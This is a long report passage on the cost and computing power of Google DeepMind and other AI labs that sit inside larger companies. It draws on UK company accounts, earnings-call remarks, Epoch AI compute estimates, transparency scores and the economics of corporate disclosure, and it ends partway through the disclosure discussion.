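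The British company may instead have stopped buying research or licences from its sister companies, or 2023 may have included a large one-off charge. Alphabet may also have moved some costs from one line to the other, which would explain part of the rise in staff costs. The internal invoices would show which explanation is right, but they are private.

Although the remainder is unexplained, it is the most the company could have paid for compute, since it also had to cover all other non-staff costs. It was £564 million (about $700 million) in 2023 and £102 million (about $130 million) in 2024. Alphabet's depreciation on property and equipment in 2024 was $15.3 billion, more than a hundred times that year's remainder. These limits apply only to what Alphabet billed to one British company, and the lab as a whole could have used far more compute.

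### Why the company is not the lab

DeepMind Technologies Limited is one legal entity within Google DeepMind, which spans several countries. Several details in the company's accounts show that the two have little in common.

The company's workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", a statement it repeats in an extract on Alphabet's investor website. In effect, the company buys researchers' time from its sister companies and sells the resulting research back to the group at a margin. Its two directors in 2024 were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was not on the board.

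It owns almost no equipment either. Its tangible assets were worth £176,000 at the end of 2024, all of them furniture and fixtures. The computers on its books had cost £709,000, but the company had written their value down to zero. About 98% of its £687 million in total assets was money that other Alphabet companies or the British tax authorities owed it.

DeepMind reported using 7.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. By comparison, SpaceX's AI computers could draw 300 megawatts at the end of that year. DeepMind's figure almost certainly leaves out the data centres that train Gemini, because it covers only the operations DeepMind controls, and the notes on emissions refer to leased offices. The figure is also only a rough measure of office energy, because DeepMind says it had to estimate more of its electricity use in 2024 than in 2023.

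A newer document gives the same impression. Large British companies must report twice a year on how quickly they pay suppliers, and DeepMind (2026) reported payments of about £15 million for the first half of 2026. That total evidently excludes most of the group's recharges, which came to £1 billion for staff alone in 2024. £15 million would also buy very few of the machines a frontier lab needs.

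The merger with Google Brain most clearly shows the gap between what the accounts report and what happened at the lab. In its accounts for both 2023 and 2024, the company states that the merger had "no impact on the operations of the company". This may be legally accurate, since the company kept supplying research to the same group under service agreements. But someone relying on these accounts would not have learned that the merger was the largest reorganisation in the lab's history.

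The company may now represent even less of the lab than it did in 2024. Google is moving control of its AI work from London to Silicon Valley, according to insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who moved to California in 2025, now leads the development of Gemini and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, while Hassabis has become Alphabet's chief scientist. If more model building now happens in California, its cost may never appear in the British company's accounts.

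### What the company may leave out

British law requires DeepMind to publish accounts, but it also allows a subsidiary of a large group to shorten them considerably.

DeepMind prepares its accounts under FRS 101, a British standard that requires fewer disclosures from companies whose parent publishes accounts for the whole group. The standard exempts it from publishing a cash flow statement and from disclosing its transactions with other wholly owned Alphabet companies. The accounts therefore give some totals, such as the recharges for staff and the balances owed within the group, but don't list what each company charged DeepMind for.

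DeepMind publishes no breakdown of its turnover, citing regulations that let directors withhold one if they believe it would seriously harm the company's interests. Outsiders therefore can't see which Alphabet companies bought the research, or in which countries. DeepMind also doesn't have to prepare consolidated accounts under section 401 of the Companies Act, because Alphabet's accounts already include it.

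These exemptions exist because readers can turn to the parent's accounts. Those accounts help a supplier judge whether the group can pay its bills, especially as Google has promised in writing to support the company for at least 12 months, but they don't help someone who wants to know what the lab costs. When Alphabet consolidates its accounts, it cancels out the internal charges, the same transactions that FRS 101 allows the subsidiary not to list. As a result, neither set of accounts itemises what Alphabet bills its lab.

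The auditor, Ernst & Young, considered the risk that managers might override the controls on payroll and administrative costs recharged by other group companies. To address this, it reviewed the company's transfer pricing policy, which sets the rules for pricing within the group, and tested the calculations behind the recharges. It also checked manual accounting entries and traced some transactions back to their source documents.

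This is good evidence that the company recorded its share of costs under the group's rules. But the auditor gave its opinion on one company's accounts and had no reason to ask whether those rules assign the lab's full cost to that company. The opinion also doesn't cover the strategic report, where DeepMind explains the 2024 fall in expenses. The auditor reads that report only to check that it is consistent with the accounts and meets legal requirements.

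### OpenAI's British subsidiary

OpenAI also has a British subsidiary, OpenAI UK, that charges its costs to an American parent, and its 2025 accounts show the same pattern as DeepMind's on a smaller scale. Its turnover rose from £79.2 million in 2024 to £293 million in 2025, while its administrative expenses rose from £64.6 million to £264.1 million, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Turnover was 1.23 times expenses in 2024 and 1.11 times in 2025.

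OpenAI's subsidiary made a profit of £31.7 million before tax and £20.3 million after. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) explains that this profit comes from the margin OpenAI pays on top of the subsidiary's costs. The whole group spent about $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Its operating loss was roughly $8 billion even without non-cash items, according to Financial Times figures cited by the Hungarian newspaper. DeepMind's £174 million profit likewise doesn't mean that Google's AI research covers its costs.

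OpenAI UK's accounts also lend some support to the idea that DeepMind's accounts no longer include its computing costs. Staff costs of £258 million made up about 98% of OpenAI UK's administrative expenses, leaving only £6 million for everything else, so its group is paying for the computing elsewhere. At DeepMind, staff and related costs rose from 59% of administrative expenses in 2023 to 91% in 2024, so its accounts now look much more like OpenAI UK's.

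The OpenAI figures also show that staff costs are an unreliable measure of research effort. OpenAI UK's average number of employees doubled from 55 to 110, but its staff costs more than quadrupled. Share awards accounted for £168 million of the 2025 total, nearly twice as much as wages and salaries. DeepMind's 22% increase in staff costs in 2024 could reflect more researchers, higher pay or more generous share awards. Its accounts give no headcount to help separate these causes, because other companies employ its staff.

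### What an outsider can use the accounts for

The accounts are most useful as a rough minimum for Google DeepMind's cost. DeepMind Technologies recorded administrative expenses of £1,114 million (about $1.4 billion) in 2024. The lab cost at least that much if the recharges are close to the real cost and most of the work belongs to Google DeepMind. Its full cost must have been higher, because the lab also has American teams and uses Alphabet's data centres. The minimum is about 14% of the other available total, that year's loss in Alphabet-level activities.

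Changes from year to year are much less reliable. The 20% fall in expenses in 2024 is more likely to reflect a change in which Alphabet company paid for what than a shrinking lab. Two years are comparable only if the group's billing rules stayed the same, and DeepMind doesn't publish those rules.

The accounts have no line for safety. If the group charges the company for safety researchers in London, their pay is included with everyone else's in the £1,012 million of staff and related costs. The cost of any compute they use may not be in the accounts. DeepMind describes its mission as building AI "responsibly", but gives no figure for what it spends on this. The strategic report's section on principal risks covers competition, changes in the law and the difficulty of keeping talented staff, but not the risk that the AI systems themselves could cause harm.

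## What executives and press reports say about how computing power is divided

Neither Alphabet's filings nor DeepMind's British accounts show how much computing power the lab receives. Executives discuss the subject mostly on earnings calls, where they present quarterly results and take questions from financial analysts. Journalists add accounts from employees, many of whom speak anonymously. In 2026 Alphabet's leaders said several times that frontier AI research comes first when chips are short, but in the answers discussed here they gave no percentage, number of chips or sum of money.

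### Google's order of priority

On Alphabet's February 2026 call, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company looks at what its own teams and outside customers want and estimates what each investment could yield in the short and long term. It then sets a total budget for the group, divides it across the organisation, and keeps reviewing the decision during the year. She named four purposes for the AI computing capacity Alphabet would buy in 2026: frontier model development by Google DeepMind, improvements to Google Services, demand from cloud customers, and Other Bets. She didn't say how much each would get.

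In July a Bernstein analyst asked how Google weighs Search against model training and the cloud business. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that Google starts with what it needs to keep developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the frontier, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Pichai said Google then gives priority to core products such as Search and YouTube, "as well as Cloud". Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) interprets this as ranking Search and YouTube ahead of Cloud, but his wording could equally mean that all three rank level.

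Frontier research could come first at Google whether it used a tenth of the company's chips or half, so readers can't infer its share from its priority. Pichai added that the amount depends on how fast the frontier moves, so the lab's share may change from year to year even if its priority stays the same.

Pichai told the Big Technology Podcast that Google Cloud is "at any given moment" giving up short-term revenue to support frontier AI development, as quoted in Mint's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. His statement is the clearest on-record evidence that Google DeepMind receives machines that Google could otherwise rent out. Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) notes that he did not say how much revenue Cloud gives up.

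In October Pichai seemed to describe the process differently, telling analysts to think of it as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise". TechCentral.ie presents this as a comment on Alphabet's overall investment, so he may not have been talking about how Google divides its existing machines.

The two remarks are compatible because Google decides how much computing power to build and how to divide it on different timescales. Data centres take years to build, and Pichai told the podcast that Google's present compute resulted from decisions he made in 2024, so the total is nearly fixed in the short term. But engineers can move a chip that is already running from a customer's work to a training run much sooner, and Google has to decide when they should.

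### Who else wants the chips

Google has already sold much of its future capacity. At the end of June 2026, Google Cloud had a backlog of $514 billion in revenue that was contracted but not yet earned. It expected to earn more than half of this within 24 months, according to Statementdog's summary of the call. That would average at least $32 billion a quarter, compared with Cloud's revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter. Pichai said it would be "incredibly difficult" to accommodate a customer asking for capacity in 2027.

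One of the largest customers is Anthropic, which has committed to using up to a million of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). If a data centre opened late, Google could delay a Google DeepMind training run without owing anyone compensation, but delaying Anthropic's work might breach their contract. Pichai said Google's businesses take existing contracts into account in their long-term plans. The lab's priority may therefore matter much less once Google has signed a large contract.

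Google's own products also need chips. AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had more than a billion monthly users by July, and the Gemini app reached a billion by October. Outside developers use the models too, through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to Google. The models processed about 22 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a minute this way in the second quarter, and nearly 32 billion by the third.

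This growth in tokens doesn't show how much more compute Google used to serve users. Google said it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, so a large rise in tokens can require a much smaller rise in compute, or none. Some requests also need far more computation per token than others because they use a larger model.

The boundary between cloud customers and the lab is also unclear. Pichai said in July that the chips Google uses to serve cloud customers mainly run Google's own models, through services such as Gemini Enterprise. Much of Google Cloud's capacity may therefore be running models that Google DeepMind built. Customers who want the chips themselves can increasingly install TPUs in their own or other companies' data centres. This saves space and electricity at Google, but it doesn't help the lab if the shortage is of chips.

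### Renting machines from other companies

Google also rents computing power from others, including SpaceX, the parent of a rival lab, and supplies computing power to another rival, Anthropic. In July Ashkenazi called the capacity Google rents a "bridging strategy" until the company finished more of its own.

Pichai said Google rented the machines because some very large cloud customers needed capacity immediately. He was willing to pay a high price for about six months to win contracts that would be profitable over several years. He did not describe the machines as extra capacity for Google DeepMind, though they could help the lab indirectly by leaving more of Google's own chips free.

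If that happens, Google Cloud bears some of the cost of giving research priority. Suppose Google keeps its own chips for the lab and rents more expensive ones for customers. The extra cost would reduce Cloud's profit and wouldn't appear with the shared AI research in Alphabet-level activities. Outsiders couldn't easily find it in Cloud's results. Cloud earned $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter, a margin of about 36%, slightly higher than in the second quarter. Cloud's growth and its TPU sales may have hidden the effect of the rent.

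### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft has given a more useful clue than Alphabet. On its January 2026 earnings call, Amy Hood, its finance chief, said that new chips went first to meet demand for Microsoft's own products, such as the Copilot assistants in Microsoft 365 and GitHub. Research and product development came next, and Azure, the cloud business, got the rest. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, rather than 39%, if it had received all the graphics processors (GPUs) that Microsoft brought into use in the previous two quarters.

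Her remark allows a rough estimate of the revenue Microsoft gave up by using some of the chips internally. Azure's revenue was more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, or nearly $19 billion in an average quarter, so one percentage point of growth was worth about $190 million a quarter. Microsoft gave up at least that much, and possibly far more, since "above 40%" has no upper limit. The figure covers chips used for Copilot as well as for research, and some of the research chips may have gone to teams outside Microsoft AI.

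Unlike Pichai, who puts frontier model development ahead of Google's products, Hood puts Microsoft's existing products ahead of research. One likely reason is that Microsoft could rely on OpenAI's models for many of its products, so a delay to its own models would have done less damage.

At Meta, the lab competes for compute mainly with advertising and the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that if very advanced AI took longer than he hoped, Meta could use the spare compute in its core business, which he said could profitably use much more than it had. This makes the investment less risky for shareholders, but it also means Meta could profitably move compute away from the lab if Zuckerberg became dissatisfied with its progress. In January 2026 Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said demand for compute within the company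 had grown faster than supply. She did not say how compute was divided between the lab and the rest of Meta.

Amazon's public statements about computing power focus on its customers' use. In February 2026 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said that most of the roughly $200 billion Amazon planned to invest that year would go to Amazon Web Services. He said the business was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it, but not how much of the investment would go to training Amazon's Nova models. Investors could reasonably infer that little capacity sat unused, but not that Amazon's AI lab was short of computing power.

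### Reports of rationing and departures

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Pichai had told Google staff at a meeting that a lack of compute had prevented the company from offering its video generator, Veo, to more users of the Gemini app. He had less reason to reassure shareholders there than he would when speaking to investors. But his example is about a product and doesn't show whether researchers were also short of chips.

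Business Insider reported in 2025, based on internal documents, that Amazon had a more formal system. Its retail division had been short of GPUs and began ranking AI projects, partly by expected financial return, before assigning them chips. The Information had reported in 2023 that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its internal teams. Both reports are about the wider company, so they are better evidence that large parent companies ration compute than that their frontier labs are short of it.

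There is less evidence that researchers leave because they can't get enough compute, though it is plausible, since companies use access to chips to recruit them. When Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta Superintelligence Labs in July 2025, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Researchers at stand-alone labs can also run short of compute. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, said on leaving in 2024 that his team had been struggling to get compute, even though OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute to that work.

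Several prominent people left Google in 2026, but the available accounts don't attribute their departures to a shortage of chips. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, two of Google's most senior engineers, left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead on Gemini, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, went with them.

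Google will be a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will also supply it with cloud services. Another customer is Ineffable Intelligence, the start-up of former DeepMind researcher David Silver. In July, Pichai named it among the labs that want Google's AI infrastructure. People who leave Google DeepMind may therefore keep using Google's data centres, but as paying customers.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

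In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy and had failed. One of their ideas was a legal structure like that of a non-profit, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. DeepMind's managers had told staff that April that the talks were over.

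A more independent DeepMind would still have had to buy compute from Google or another supplier, and might have needed a long contract like Anthropic's. Such a contract would have let it plan its research around a guaranteed amount of compute, but it would have had to find the money to pay for it. Because the talks failed, Google continued to provide the lab's money and compute and to decide how much of each it received.

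Hassabis stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026 but remains its chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, oversees frontier research, Gemini's development, the Gemini app and the developer teams, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, which reproduces part of Pichai's email to staff. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, as Hassabis did, so the reporting line alone is not evidence that the lab lost independence. It matters more that a founder who had once sought autonomy no longer runs the lab.

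Pichai said on the record that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis said he wanted more time for large projects. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports a similar account from two anonymous people familiar with Hassabis's thinking. They said that nobody had forced him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Such sources are often close to the person they describe, so these two may have wanted to protect his reputation.

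Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, emphasizes the lab's difficulties more, describing a restructuring that followed model delays and a series of senior departures. The Straits Times' *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race* reported that Google had intended to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but was still testing it with partners in late July. These accounts are compatible, since Hassabis may have wanted to leave for a year before he did, and still have gone when he did because the models were late.

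### Protection or pressure

A rich parent company can protect research from the need to raise money. Google kept funding DeepMind through its loss-making years, including work with no obvious product such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2019 the Alphabet group waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. This is probably the capital contribution that still appears in the British company's accounts. In June 2026 Alphabet expected to raise about $85 billion from new shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Pichai's statement that Cloud gives up revenue for frontier AI also supports the view that the parent protects research.

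But demand for products may leave less room for research with no commercial value. Albergotti argues that Google has reorganised itself to release AI products faster, and that by June Hassabis seemed uninterested in discussing them. Kavukcuoglu now runs both the Gemini app and frontier research, so he has to weigh the needs of a billion users against experiments that may never lead to a product. Ashkenazi's method of dividing investment also favours projects for which managers can estimate future income. The Business Times saw a sign of the cloud business's growing importance when its chief, Thomas Kurian, appeared on an earnings call for the first time in October.

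The evidence suggests that compute for large models such as Gemini 4 is better protected from competing demands than compute for other kinds of research. Pichai promised enough compute to compete at the frontier and justified this partly by the benefits to Search and Cloud. In July, he said Google was applying much of its compute and effort to Gemini 4. A team working on Gemini could get all the chips it asks for while another team in the same lab, studying a scientific problem or AI safety, waits for months. When Pichai ranked Google's priorities for compute in July, he didn't mention safety research. Its share could come out of the compute for frontier development, but he didn't say so.

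These statements are selective because the speakers have reasons to make them. By July investors were worried that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it helped Pichai to say that the lab came first. It also helped him to say that Cloud was short of capacity, which suggests that the business could be growing faster. American securities law forbids executives from misleading investors about important facts, but a phrase like "first priority" is too vague to prove false. A percentage would be easier to check, and Google's customers and rivals could use it too.

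Anonymous accounts have a different bias, because employees who fail to get chips have more reason to call a journalist than those who get them. People who have resigned may also prefer to blame a shortage of chips rather than a failed project. Journalists can check a story with several people, but few employees know how the whole company's compute is divided. A researcher can accurately report waiting three weeks to start a training run without knowing whether the chips went to a cloud customer, to Search or to another team in the lab.

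## Outside estimates of how much computing power a lab uses

Companies rarely say how much compute their labs use, so researchers estimate it from things they can observe, such as chip sales, a data centre's cooling equipment or the size of a finished model. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on chips, data centres and AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave figures for five American labs, three of which are inside larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI.

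Chips differ in speed, so these figures use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The unit compares only the peak speeds on specification sheets, but memory and network connections also affect how much useful work a chip does.

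### Counting chips

One method starts with the revenue that chip makers report, which gives a rough total of the chips they sold. Researchers then estimate how many went to each buyer:

> compute owned = chips sold × buyer's share × H100e per chip

Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI counts only the main types of AI chip.

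Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up about three-quarters of its fleet. They are harder to count because Google designs them mainly for its own data centres, so most never have a retail price or an outside buyer. One clue to their number is the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them to Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at between 3.07 million and 4.55 million H100e, and its Nvidia chips at between 0.95 million and 1.58 million. The TPU range is slightly narrower in proportion, perhaps because Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys.

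Some of the chips a company has bought are still in storage, in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. On that assumption, only about 69% of Google's chips (range 55% to 88%) would have been running at the end of 2025, because Google was buying so quickly.

### Measuring data centres

Researchers can also start from the buildings. Large AI data centres need cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, all of which usually show up in satellite images. Local permits often give the number and size of the generators. Where the cooling equipment is visible, Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computers, called IT power, and then the number of chips:

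> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other computing equipment)

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

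SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts. By November, the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity in November, probably because Amazon's Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per watt than Nvidia's newer ones.

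Adding up the sites doesn't give a company's total, because the database covers only about 45% of the world's AI compute (range 30% to 78%). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a site's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can use many of these machines remotely. Rental agreements are often secret, and satellite images don't show whether Google uses a building to train Gemini or to select adverts.

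### Working out a training run

Researchers can also estimate how many arithmetic operations it took to train a particular model. There are two common formulas:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
>
> training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves.

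Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to try both formulas on a model from an embedded lab. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported using about 30.8 million H100 chip-hours. An H100's peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used is 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the second formula gives about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16% more than the first.

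Outsiders have to guess how many parameters a closed model has and how many tokens it was trained on. If each guess could be half or double the true number, an estimate of training compute that multiplies them could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Epoch AI said in May 2026, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, that data on closed frontier models was limited after early 2025. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

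Even a perfect estimate would cover only the final training run, which may be a small part of what the lab uses. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### How OpenAI used its compute in 2024

In 2025 Epoch AI published a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute. Epoch took the total from press reports and estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Subtracting the research total from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion gives a rough figure for the cost of serving users.

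| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | $ billion, approximate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, synthetic data and other research | 4.5 | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | 0.5 | 7% |
| Serving users (the remainder) | 1.8 | 26% |

On these figures, someone who added up the cost of training OpenAI's released models would have found only about a tenth of its research compute. The split between research and serving users also changes quickly. By 2025, each took about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI.

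No comparable breakdown seems to exist for an embedded lab. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, so reporters could learn about its cloud bill, while Google DeepMind mostly uses machines its parent owns. The nearest equivalent is in SpaceX's prospectus. Epoch AI found that "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs in SpaceX's AI business rose by $1.44 billion in 2025 under research and development, but by only $412 million under cost of revenue. Depreciation on its GPUs rose by another $1.67 billion. These figures suggest that research drove most of the growth, but they include the social network X and give only increases, not totals.

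### From Google's chips to Google DeepMind

To estimate Google DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with all the chips Google owns, subtracts those not yet running, and estimates the lab's share of the rest. The estimate includes the compute used to serve the lab's models to users.

The last step relies on one of the few percentages Alphabet has given. Ashkenazi said around half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025, and just over half in 2026. She didn't say whether she was measuring power, money or processing capacity. The lab's share can't be worked out from that split, because Cloud's half includes businesses' use of Gemini and the other half includes Search and advertising.

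Epoch's central guesses are that the lab accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

> 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of Google's working chips

The range widens at each step. The last row of this table is an added illustration. It assumes that research takes between half and three-quarters of the lab's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025 and 2024.

| Step | Central estimate, million H100e | Range, million H100e | High ÷ low |
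|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owns | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | 1.4 |
| Chips in operation | 3.42 | 2.62–4.55 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind, including serving users | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind's research only | – | 0.5–1.9 | 3.8 |

The first three ranges cover the middle 90% of results from a simulation that draws each input at random many times. High values for some inputs partly cancel low values for others. Google DeepMind would have about 0.7 million H100e if every input were at the bottom of its range, and about 3.7 million if every input were at the top.

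The simulation can't improve the guesses it uses. Epoch AI puts the lab's share of the Cloud half at 20% to 61%, reasoning that businesses probably used Gemini less than they used the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its range for the internal half is 40% to 81%. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, has estimated that training at Google DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. If Cloud really had half, that would leave only a tenth of the total for Search, adverts and consumer use of Gemini. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to clients instead of publishing it, so outsiders can't easily resolve the conflict.

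Alphabet's accounts offer a weak check on outside estimates. Epoch AI suggests that by the end of 2025, Alphabet-level activities included AI research costing $15 billion to $20 billion a year. If half of that paid for compute, at a little under $1 per H100e per hour, it would cover more than a million H100e for research alone. Epoch's analysts thought this "perhaps too high".

### Why sharing makes the estimates worse

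The ranges for the five labs at the end of 2025 differ a good deal in width.

| Lab | Central estimate, million H100e | Range, million H100e | High ÷ low | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | Power capacity OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | Power capacity estimated in an OpenAI memo |
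| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| xAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 | Chips at two known sites |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that an outsider can't tell which had more compute. OpenAI's figure is more dependable because it can be estimated in two ways. When Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices, it got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million it had calculated from power. For the end of 2024, the two estimates were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Google DeepMind has neither a published power figure nor a cloud bill to compare.

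xAI has the narrowest range although it is an embedded lab. At the end of 2025, it could use nearly all the chips at Colossus 1 and 2, so an estimate of the sites was also a good estimate of the lab. The difficulty at Google and Meta comes from sharing machines with other businesses, not from ownership as such.

xAI's compute has since become harder to estimate. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two sites, of which Epoch AI thought roughly 1.1 million remained for xAI after Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1. Google was then due to rent another 110,000 GPUs from October, for $920 million a month.

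Epoch's analysts assume that Meta's lab had between 33% and 81% of the company's working chips and its recommendation systems had the rest, a range they call "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". Meta's statement in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its core business is weak evidence of how it divided its chips, because core spending includes things other than AI. For example, if 70% of capex went to AI and 51% to the core business, the core business's share might include all the non-AI spending (30% of capex), leaving 21% of capex for recommendation systems. That would be 30% of the AI spending, with the other 70% going to generative AI.

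Researchers also have to decide what counts as the lab's work. A model that Google DeepMind develops may improve Google's advertising system, and Epoch AI says it hasn't fully resolved which work to count. Epoch had no figures for Microsoft AI, Amazon's AGI group or the Chinese labs when it launched the estimates.

### What companies disclose themselves

Outsiders would have to guess less if companies answered a few standard questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main models and business practices. Nine of the items concern compute, including the amount used for the final training run, the total with experiments, the hardware, the energy used, and how the company divides compute among the teams that build and release the model.

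The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average fell partly because the researchers changed many questions and raised the standard for some answers. Among the companies with embedded labs, xAI scored 14, tying for last place, and Alibaba scored 26. Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, that averaged 36. Meta's score had fallen by 29 points, roughly half, in a year.

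Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that Google, Amazon, xAI and OpenAI scored zero on basic model information, which includes the model's size. Without this information, outsiders have to guess when they use the formula based on parameters and tokens. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing its training compute in 2025, after giving a figure of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024.

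IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all the questions. But even a full score on the compute questions wouldn't reveal Google DeepMind's share of Google's machines, because the question about internal allocation covers only the teams working on the model, not the cloud customers and advertising systems that use the same chips.

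## Why companies keep internal allocations private

IBM's near-perfect transparency score suggests that most AI companies could disclose more about their compute than they do. A company may stay silent because the figures would help its rivals, because shareholders might object to the spending, or because it has no meaningful figure to publish. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and companies seldom say which matters most. Economists have studied these reasons for decades, but mostly in industrial firms, so their findings apply to AI labs only by analogy.

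### When silence costs less than disclosure

In theory, investors could force companies to disclose by assuming the worst about those that don't. Suppose investors know only that each company in a group is worth between zero and $100 million, with every value equally likely. If all the companies stayed silent, investors would pay the average, $50 million, for each. Every company worth more than that would gain by proving its value. The remaining silent companies would then be worth $25 million on average, so those worth more than $25 million would disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only worthless companies had any reason to stay silent.

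In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. A company at the threshold gains nothing either way:

> threshold value − cost of disclosure = average value of silent companies

If disclosure costs $10 million, the threshold for disclosing in this example is $20 million. A company worth exactly $20 million would be worth $10 million after disclosing, which is also the average value of the silent companies, whose values range from zero to $20 million.

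| Cost of disclosure, $ million | Companies stay silent below, $ million | Price of a silent company, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 (all stay silent) | 50 |

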